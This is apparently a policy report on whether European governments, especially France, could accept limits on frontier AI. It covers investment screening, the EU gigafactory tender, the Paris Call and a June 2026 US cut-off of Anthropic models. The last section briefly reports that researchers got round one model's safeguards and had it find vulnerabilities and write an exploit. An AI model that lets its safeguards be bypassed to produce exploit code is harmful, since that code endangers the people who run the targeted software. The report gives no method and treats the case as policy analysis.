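### Screening, merger control and public money

France can legally block many takeovers. An investor from outside the EU needs the economy minister's permission to take control of a French company in a sensitive field or to acquire more than 25% of its voting rights. Sensitive fields include AI research. The minister can refuse or set conditions. Under the EU's 2019 screening regulation, the European Commission and other member states can comment on a foreign investment, but the host state decides whether to allow it. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in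 certain fields, including AI, but would leave the final decision to the host state.

No European government is publicly known to have used such powers to block an American purchase of an AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind before the current rules existed, and AMD completed its purchase of Silo AI without visible difficulty. France could at most review the transfer of Hugging Face's Paris operation, because the parent company is already American.

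Competition law has come closer to preventing such purchases. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British processor designer, for $40 billion. The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021, the American Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal two months later, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022. The case is a limited precedent for AI laboratories because Arm designs chips and an American regulator also opposed the deal.

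Small AI companies often escape EU merger review because the rules are based on turnover instead of price. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli maker of software for managing AI chips, only because Italy had referred it. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. Nvidia still sued the Commission for accepting the case, and a victory could limit reviews of similar deals, as Digital Watch's *Nvidia takes legal action against EU antitrust investigation* explained. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises the same problem at a much higher price. The EU's main test requires at least two of the companies involved to each have more than €250 million of turnover within the EU, and the alternative test requires more than €100 million. Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is about €130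 million, so it probably fails both. The authority known to be inquiring is the US Department of Justice, which is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

Public investment may do more than screening to keep a laboratory independent, because it gives founders another source of money. The Scaleup Europe Fund, backed by the EU and managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, co-led Mistral's September funding round, as cash.ch reported. The fund's target size is about €5 billion, less than half of what Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face. The Commission is also preparing a European fund for technological sovereignty that could buy stakes in AI, semiconductor and satellite communications companies, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației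 cu care se confruntă europenii*.

### How foreign ownership changes the price of restraint

A host country loses less from restraint if an American company already owns the laboratory. If DeepMind had to stop training frontier models, Google's shareholders would bear most of the financial loss. Britain would lose skilled jobs and tax revenue, but Google has owned the company since 2014. Germany probably has no independent laboratory that trains general-purpose models as large as Mistral's, so it could lose less than France from a compute ceiling. This difference might divide the two governments in a negotiation.

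The same losses make Mistral harder to limit, because governments that have watched other companies leave are likely to protect the one that stayed. Mistral's industrial partnerships now give more governments a reason to do so. At a summit at the Élysée Palace, Mistral and seven large industrial companies, including BMW, Siemens, SAP, Nokia and ASML, promised to work together on AI projects. President Emmanuel Macron said there that Europeans were convinced they could win the race with the United States and China. HotNews.ro reported that BMW and Siemens plan to develop models with Mistral for designing and testing vehicles. German ministers would therefore hear objections to a ceiling from some of their country's largest manufacturers, even with no laboratory of their own to defend.

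American ownership also lets Washington make decisions for people and services in Europe. If the United States restricted its own companies, Google would have to apply the limit to DeepMind's researchers in London, whatever the British government thought. Hugging Face has been subject to American law since 2017, so an American order to remove certain models could cut off new downloads in Europe, though existing copies would still work. France could not count on Washington to issue such an order to enforce an agreement the United States had not signed. Nvidia would also have a reason to resist such an order. According to Alliancy, it told American financial regulators that open models could support demand for its products, and it complained that others were lobbying to restrict them.

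## The EU's AI gigafactories

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the EU would help pay for AI gigafactories, large computing centres for training and running advanced models. Almost two years later, no consortium has won a contract. Europe could therefore still accept limits on these sites as part of an agreement on frontier AI before investors have put in most of the money.

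### From announcement to tender

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the Commission had expected four or five candidates but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. The EU responded by raising the number of sites it would fund to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But it halved the planned public support from €20 billion to €10 billion, as e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reported.

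The call for tenders came out on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, runs the competition. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide it into two phases and two lots, one for medium sites and one for large ones. They give chip numbers in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance.

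| Requirement or payment, per site | Medium (up to four sites) | Large (up to three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU contribution, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU contribution, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match each EU contribution. Eighteen of them, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times, but the Netherlands has not.

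The EU and the member states will buy computing time for five years from when a site opens, rather than pay for construction directly. The operator must finance the building, staff and electricity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes these purchases as guaranteed demand. If a public buyer wants to train a very large model, the operator should make its best efforts to provide a single undivided block of chips, but does not have to guarantee one.

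### Who has applied

Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments could complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. It also told anyone who had already bid to resubmit, for technical reasons, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for large sites now have until 30 December, as ECO reported in *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

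With both lots still open, there is no official list of bidders, but several groups have announced plans. The Spanish government and the regional government of Catalonia are preparing a bid for a large site with Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Portugal, which is negotiating a joint bid with Spain, has authorised up to €200 million for computing time and expects its part to cost about €4 billion, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, mentions a French bid called AION. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague and intends to open it even if its bid loses, so cancelling the EU programme would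 not stop every project that hopes to join it.

Some potential bidders doubt that the sites would be profitable. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews in which they complained that few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Industry experts put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models, and criticised the tender for requiring an equal split. The actual rule applies only to the computing time that public buyers purchase, which it divides between platforms for developing models and ready-made AI services. If the estimate of demand is right, a ceiling on training would leave the sites most of their business.

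### Money committed and money hoped for

The Commission presents the programme as worth €30 billion, with €10 billion from public funds and €20 billion from private investors. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, from the budget that ends in 2027. National governments must match it, which would bring the total for the first phase to at least €2 billion, about 7% of the €30 billion. As of November, some governments had not finished committing their share.

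Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed on. The matching national money is only indicative, and the €20 billion in private money is a forecast.

Even the full €10 billion may be hard to reach. The EU will contribute no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, including chips, networks, cooling and system software. To receive the maximum €1 billion, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on such equipment, yet EuroHPC JU estimates that a site will cost "at least" €4–5 billion in total. A €5 billion site would receive less than €850 million from the EU, because some of the €5 billion would be spent on buildings.

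For now, governments could abandon the second phase at little direct cost. That will change if they approve the next budget and operators start borrowing against the promised purchases.

### How large a site would be

EU law requires a gigafactory to have three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful of the EU's AI factories, which are 19 smaller centres built around public supercomputers. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A large gigafactory would eventually have just over four times as many, but the first phase, the only one with firm funding, requires less than twice JUPITER's capacity.

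A consortium could meet the requirement with far fewer than the 100,000 latest-generation chips that news reports often cite. The tender's formula combines a chip's speed in several number formats with the speed of its memory. Under that formula, and with Nvidia's published figures, a Grace Blackwell chip, the type Mistral used, counts as about 3.4 H100s. Around 29,000 of them would be enough for a large site. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need about 60 MW, well under the required 150 MW, so the site would have room to expand.

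A full large site could train far bigger models than Mistral can today. With the same 90 days and 40% utilisation as in the estimate for Mistral's cluster, and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100, the result is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about ten times Mistral's figure. With Blackwell chips the result would be closer to 2 × 10²⁶, because the tender's formula counts their low-precision arithmetic, which a 16-bit training run does not use. In either case, the site would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose within half a day.

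It would still be small by American standards. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) listed Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating site in September, with about 946 MW, more than six times the minimum for a large gigafactory. At their minimum size, all seven European sites would total 930 MW, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone, spread across at least seven countries. American companies will also have built more by the time the European sites open. If governments sign contracts in late 2027, the first phase could start as late as mid-2029.

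These comparisons suggest that the EU is aiming well short of matching the United States. Its officials still describe the sites as places to train frontier models, but Europe can meet the minimum they set by improving on its own best computer.

### American chips and control from outside

The sites will depend mainly on American chips. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware. BTW Media points out that these letters are neither orders nor delivery guarantees. The tender encourages but does not require bidders to add European chips in the second phase. Its software terms are firmer, with each site expected to run a European-controlled system within four years of opening.

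The tender's sovereignty rules require a company controlled from within the EU to lead each project, EU-based staff to operate the critical systems, and operational data to stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign law. These rules may protect a hospital's records from an American court, but they cannot guarantee that Nvidia will deliver chips. They also allow foreign companies to take part, including those from the United States and the United Arab Emirates. An American cloud company could rent part of a site and run its own services there without meeting most of the sovereignty rules.

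This dependence would let the United States enforce a compute limit on Europe without Europe's consent. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling and the EU refused to join, the United States could stop exports of advanced chips before the second phase, which is due to supply 60% of a large site's minimum capacity and two-thirds of a medium site's.

As with Mistral's existing chips, an export ban would work less well after delivery. The 40,000 H100-equivalents in a large site's first phase could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly three months, and probably only a lack of spare parts or software support would stop them. The United States would therefore have the most control over European training before the sites open. It would also have less reason to offer concessions for a European promise that it could largely enforce itself. Europe's main leverage in return is ASML, because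 makers of advanced chips need its machines.

### Foreign-financed data centres in France

France is attracting far larger sums from abroad than the EU is offering. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has promised up to €75 billion for 5 GW of AI data centres, with a first phase of about €45 billion and 3.1 GW in the northern region of Hauts-de-France. That phase would have more than three times the minimum power of all seven gigafactories combined. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies pledged about €93 billion across 71 projects at the Choose France investment summit. The Canadian investor Brookfield is also spending more in France. Gulf investors are interested too, and in February 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion for a one-gigawatt campus.

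These are pledges, and much of the capacity may never be built. If it is, France will host a lot of computing power but may not decide how it is used. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, so American developers are plausible tenants. The public gigafactories, by contrast, must reserve some computing time for European researchers and authorities, and a public body will oversee changes of ownership. This difference would shrink if an American cloud company became a gigafactory's main customer.

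As the host, France could still require operators to report large training runs and admit inspectors, and as a last resort it could cut off their electricity. In a negotiation over compute, 5 GW of inspectable capacity could give France more influence than Mistral does, even if others owned every chip. But the French government has courted these investors with cheap nuclear power and would be reluctant to drive them away with restrictions that other countries did not impose.

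### The Tech Creators meeting

At an Élysée summit on 2 December 2026, Mistral and seven industrial companies, including Airbus and Ericsson, promised to work together. The eight "tech creators" were taking part in an initiative launched by Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. Mistral and ASML promised to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens agreed to set up large centres for designing chips for cars, aircraft and robots, which could eventually reduce Europe's dependence on American designs.

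The French presidency claimed that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output at some point between 2030 and 2035. Macron conceded that nobody had yet set timelines or budgets, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, which cites Bloomberg. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, less than the estimated cost of one gigafactory.

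The meeting is better evidence of political mood than of investment. According to HotNews.ro, von der Leyen told the participants that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Leaders who hold that view will probably see a European promise to stop building as a further loss of control, unless the agreement also guarantees access or restrains the United States and China. Jetten's role also shows that the Dutch government wants more European computing capacity, though it has stayed out of the gigafactory purchase.

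### Proposals for a shared laboratory

Some researchers want governments to pool their efforts in one laboratory. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which institutes in France, Germany, Sweden, Britain and Canada wrote together, addresses "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that the bridge powers could build competitive frontier models and avoid depending on the United States or China if they combined their computing power, data and researchers, and that rising costs will soon make this much harder.

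The plan relies on computing power that does not yet exist. Its sponsors count AI factories and planned gigafactories as more than €20 billion of capacity that governments could use at frontier scale. But private consortia will run the gigafactories, and the EU and member states expect to buy computing time worth at most 34% of the equipment's cost. Governments would need new contracts, or a site of their own, to combine that time into a single training run. The plan has a stronger case on talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leading countries.

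*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and govern together. The AI version would have enough computing power to train its own frontier models. It would also do safety research and work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

Both proposals aim to bring another developer to the frontier, so neither is a form of restraint. A shared laboratory could still make restraint easier if its members agreed to train their largest models nowhere else. Inspectors would have one site to watch instead of seven, and no member would have to worry that another was getting ahead. Tolga Bilge's plan uses a joint laboratory in this way, but it includes the leading powers. A group without them would restrain only countries that are already behind.

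France would probably find such a bargain harder to accept than most of its partners. A country with no large laboratory would gain a vote over a model it could not have built alone, whereas France would have to share decisions it can now influence through Mistral. Mistral's investors would also want to know whether the new institution was a customer or a competitor.

### Whether new computing centres make restraint harder

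Once the gigafactories exist, more people will have reasons to oppose a limit. Operators will owe money on their chips, eighteen governments will have bought or helped to buy computing time, and the sites will provide jobs in at least seven countries. Because an AI treaty would probably need the consent of every member state, opposition from one or two governments could delay it for years. Von der Leyen has also described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence, so backing away from it would embarrass the Commission.

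The strength of that opposition would depend on the kind of restraint. A ban on large clusters would make the sites nearly worthless, but under a ceiling on training runs, operators could still run existing models, adapt smaller ones and do scientific work. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows large groups of chips in declared, inspected facilities. The EU could further reduce the operators' losses by promising to keep buying computing time for permitted uses.

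The sites could also give Europe more influence in negotiations over safety standards or a pause. CFG argues that this influence would depend partly on Europe's technical capacity and investment, as well as its experience of regulation. It wants Europe to develop ways to track hardware and keep tamper-evident records of what chips do, so that rival powers could rely on European checks. A gigafactory would be a sensible place to try this because its operator must already screen all the site's users, including those who come through an American cloud company, and a public body will monitor who they are.

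Those checks are meant to keep out users who might threaten European security, and they do not limit what an approved company trains. EuroHPC JU could also require operators to log large training runs and accept any future international ceiling. It would be wise to do so before signing the first contracts, which are due to last six and a half years, because operators would probably ask for compensation if it tried to add these conditions later.

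## From the 2025 Paris summit to the 2026 Paris Call

In November 2023 the French government opposed binding rules for the developers of advanced AI models. Three years later Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, in which developers promise to support outside testing, share news of serious incidents and keep the means to shut a model down. France may have moved towards restraint, or it may have accepted procedures that barely constrain it while it builds as fast as it can.

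### The paper of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted it to include binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this, arguing that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under their proposal, developers would follow a compulsory code of conduct and publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits. Companies that broke the code would face no penalties at first, though governments could add some later.

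France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral was about seven months old, and Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was advising it and campaigning against strict rules. Germany still had high hopes for Aleph Alpha.

The three governments lost the main argument in December, when negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Open-weight models below that threshold got lighter treatment, which suited Mistral. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but France approved the Act with the other member states in February 2024.

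The dispute concerned only procedural duties. A government that resisted penalties for a missing model card, partly for the sake of a company with almost no revenue, would surely have rejected a limit on training.

### From Bletchley to the AI Action Summit

Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park earlier that November. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, the summits had three aims: to strengthen the science of frontier risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on cross-border risks.

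At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including Mistral went further by promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company would choose its own thresholds. CFG pointed out in its advice to the French organisers that ministers had also accepted that governments had a role in identifying the thresholds at which risks become severe. The summits were therefore moving slowly towards agreed limits when France took over.

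France renamed its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Safety became part of one of five themes; the other four were jobs, culture, AI in the public interest and international governance. Much of the news was about investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the EU presented a €200 billion plan, with €150 billion to come from large companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The EU's plan included the gigafactories.

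The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could stifle the AI industry and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement. It gave no detailed reason, but Vance's speech left little doubt that it objected to European regulation. Britain, which had hosted its own summit on AI risks, also declined, citing its national interest. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

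The text of the statement published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement committed them to little. In the passage on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but set no thresholds.

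### Critics and defenders of the summit

AI safety specialists were mostly disappointed. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the summit a setback for global management of AI risk, at a time when developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described ambiguous pledges as a step backwards for international collaboration. He told Deccan Herald that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

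The Paris summit's defenders had a different idea of what such a meeting was for. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired it, stressed the danger of leaving poorer countries behind. Macron answered Vance by insisting on rules and a "framework of trust", though he also wanted Europe to simplify its regulation. The French organisers could also claim to have brought in China, which had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. But the text China signed in Paris required almost nothing of it, so its signature is weak evidence that it would sign a stricter one.

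France had not abandoned the subject entirely. Shortly before the summit, it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which coordinates the work of existing public bodies. Regardless of what Macron said about investment, this gave France a technical institution it could use later.

### European answers to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow frontier development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed. Since both men ran companies well ahead of Mistral, European governments had an unusual chance to ask for a limit that would also restrain the leading companies.

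On 21 September, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked for oversight. Støre said they were responding to concerns expressed by people from AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Yet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that the organisers chose not to request a slowdown or a pause.

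The Call for Control asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Call does not specify where the thresholds should lie or what states should do once a model has crossed one.

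*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 launch signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two, its president and its prime minister. Eight of the countries are in the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. France did not sign, and neither did Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States or China. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the text was not binding.

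France's reasons for staying out are unclear, but it can hardly have objected to a new institution, because within days Macron himself called for an international AI organisation at a meeting with Pope Leo XIV in the Élysée Palace. He said that the best models should not be concentrated in the hands of a few people who would decide for all of humanity, and that progress must not lead to a loss of control, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. Macron may have preferred to lead his own initiative.

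Macron's argument combines worries about safety and rank. A treaty that stopped everyone at the same level could address both. A tiered regime that left a few American companies at the frontier might reduce the risk of losing control, but it would create the concentration he objected to.

The Commission was less interested in new arrangements. Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days later, in October, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyber attacks. Neither Macron nor any EU leader appears to have endorsed the laboratory heads' call to slow down. When EU leaders met in Dublin in November to discuss AI, their agenda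 combined safety with developing European technology and adding computing capacity.

### The commitments in the Paris Call

Macron convened about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and published the Paris Call the same day. In the preamble, the signatories credit earlier efforts, including the Call for Control, which France had not signed, and the G7 meeting in June. The National (2026) reported that European leaders at that meeting asked the United States to share its newest models. The rest of the text contains three groups of commitments.

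**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, focusing on cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This would be useful to France, whose institute will rely heavily on foreign findings. But the signatories set no shared limit on how much danger is acceptable.

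On responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life. National authorities will establish or recognise those standards, so each government can largely decide how demanding they are. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company plenty of room to refuse.

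Developers also commit to having ways to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This is the part of the Call closest to restraint, because it covers unreleased models. It requires developers to be able to shut models down but does not specify when they must do so. The Seoul commitments were stronger in this respect, since companies promised to stop if a model exceeded their own thresholds.

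The words "within their control" also mean that Mistral has no duty over the copies of Large 4 that others have downloaded. On open weights, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards and the importance of addressing that risk without losing the benefits of open release. Mistral could agree to this without changing its plans for the next model.

The signatories will share information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI systems and other early signs of serious harm, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments will also offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without retaliation. States without a leading laboratory would benefit most, because they would learn about problems that currently only the developer and perhaps its own government know about.

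The table sets the Call beside the company commitments made in Seoul and the Call for Control.

| | Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies assess risks, including before deployment | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | Independent evaluation where appropriate |
| When to stop | When risks exceed the company's own thresholds | No rule, but states meet when a model crosses a threshold | No rule, but developers keep the means to shut down |
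| New institution | None | States explore creating one | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Deadline | Publish safety frameworks by the 2025 Paris summit | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Paris Call sets no limits on compute or capabilities. Libnanews observed that the French presidency had announced no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call lacked teeth. In 2025 CeSIA had helped organise an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The Call was published seven weeks before that deadline and contains no red lines.

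Even the wording on verification differs between governments. The version on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. An early draft may explain the difference, but the omission matters because verification is the only item on the list that an agreement on restraint could not work without.

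### Who signed the Paris Call

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry posted the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those three may have joined overnight, since the Call was open to new signatures, or the ministry may have confused participants with signatories. Stanciuc still counted six that evening. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did take part and promised to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

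Every state on the Canadian list except France had already backed the Call for Control, which is stricter about testing and goes further on a new institution. The Paris Call therefore added only the host government. Germany and Spain signed the September text but not the Paris Call, and the EU did not sign the Paris Call either.

The ten companies that signed are a more substantial addition. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, though the Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Four research and advocacy groups also signed, including Bengio's organisation, LawZero. Bengio had just joined other scientists in arguing that voluntary industry commitments were not enough, so LawZero's signature should not be taken to mean that it considers the Call sufficient.

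The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. The absence of Chinese developers matters particularly for open-weight models, where they lead. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities, but the Canadian list has only 20 signatories, well under half of the participants.

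### How far France has moved

France's view of the risks has changed since 2023. Under that year's joint paper, the law would largely leave the foundation model itself alone. In the Paris Call, France accepted that developers need outside scrutiny even before they release a model, and named loss of control as a danger. Macron went a little further in November 2026. According to Focus' *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*, he said that AI should be audited and certified in advance, roughly as toys are.

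Macron's comparison with toys does not necessarily imply strict oversight of AI. Under EU law, most toy manufacturers can certify their own products if they follow recognised standards, and only some toys need an outside examination. Macron did not say whether he had the same system in mind for AI, which would let Mistral declare its own model safe, or whether he meant that an independent body could refuse permission to release a model, which would be a large change from France's position in 2023.

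The Paris Call would also require very little new work from Mistral, because EU law already requires much of what it contains. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral had also already allowed some outside testing of Large 4. The new work would mainly be publishing test results in a common format and showing that it can interrupt a training run.

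It is also unclear whether the Call covers Mistral's models, since the text does not define a frontier model. But Macron has made it hard for the company to claim an exemption. In his remarks asking for certification, he described Mistral as one of the world's few developers of frontier models, and named France and Canada as the countries best placed to compete after the United States and China. Three weeks later, he told industrial leaders that Europeans could win the race.

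France even stands to gain from procedures of this kind. The companies with the most capable models have the most to disclose, and most of them are American. France would learn more about their systems, and hear about accidents sooner, in exchange for disclosures about a model that scores far lower. The French government can therefore sincerely support transparency without intending to slow down.

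The evidence therefore suggests that France has accepted undemanding procedures rather than restraint. It has taken on duties that it once resisted, but in each episode it has protected Mistral's freedom to train larger models and publish them. France would show a change more convincingly by accepting a rule that could stop Mistral from doing something it wanted to do, such as a requirement that developers delay the release of open weights if an independent evaluator finds a serious danger. The Call gives France the beginnings of a system for making such findings, and adding a rule of this kind to that system would be easier than negotiating one from nothing.

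### The presidential election of April 2027

Macron cannot stand again in April 2027 because the French constitution allows only two consecutive terms. The Paris Call is a political declaration and not a treaty, so his successor could abandon it without a vote in parliament.

At least two candidates have said they want more oversight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, praised Macron's proposal for an international institution to control AI and pointed out that the pope, China and about twenty other states had made similar proposals. Mélenchon has long opposed French alignment with the United States, so he would probably be more willing than Macron to work with Beijing and less willing to accept a regime run from Washington.

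Olivier Faure, the leader of the Socialist Party, made a more detailed proposal. He wants experts and heads of state to review the capabilities and limits of AI at regular international meetings, like those on climate change. In France, he would create a public body similar to the medicines agency to test AI systems before they reach the market and identify those that pose a high risk to humanity. If that body could refuse approval, as a medicines agency can, Faure's plan would be stricter than anything in the Paris Call. But the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market, so France would probably need to persuade its partners to change the Act before it could block a general-purpose model on its own.

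Neither candidate has proposed a compute ceiling or a pause in these statements, and both are on the left. The National Rally, the far-right party that led most first-round polls during 2025, has generally opposed new powers for Brussels and favoured national control of industry. A president from that party would probably defend Mistral at least as strongly as Macron has, and might resist foreign inspectors in French data centres. Other governments would therefore have good reason to wait for the election result before offering France much in return for a promise of restraint.

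## The American cut-off of June 2026 and the offer of trusted-partner access

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and Europeans could use neither for almost three weeks. This is the most direct test of junior status, because the US government changed the terms of access in one evening without asking the Europeans who relied on it.

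### The order and its withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few vetted organisations an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, under Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members.

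The order came three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

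The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was a minor lapse, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the United States cut off its allies over an ability that was already available elsewhere.

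Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review of the decision had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department therefore had no guaranteed chance to speak up for allies.

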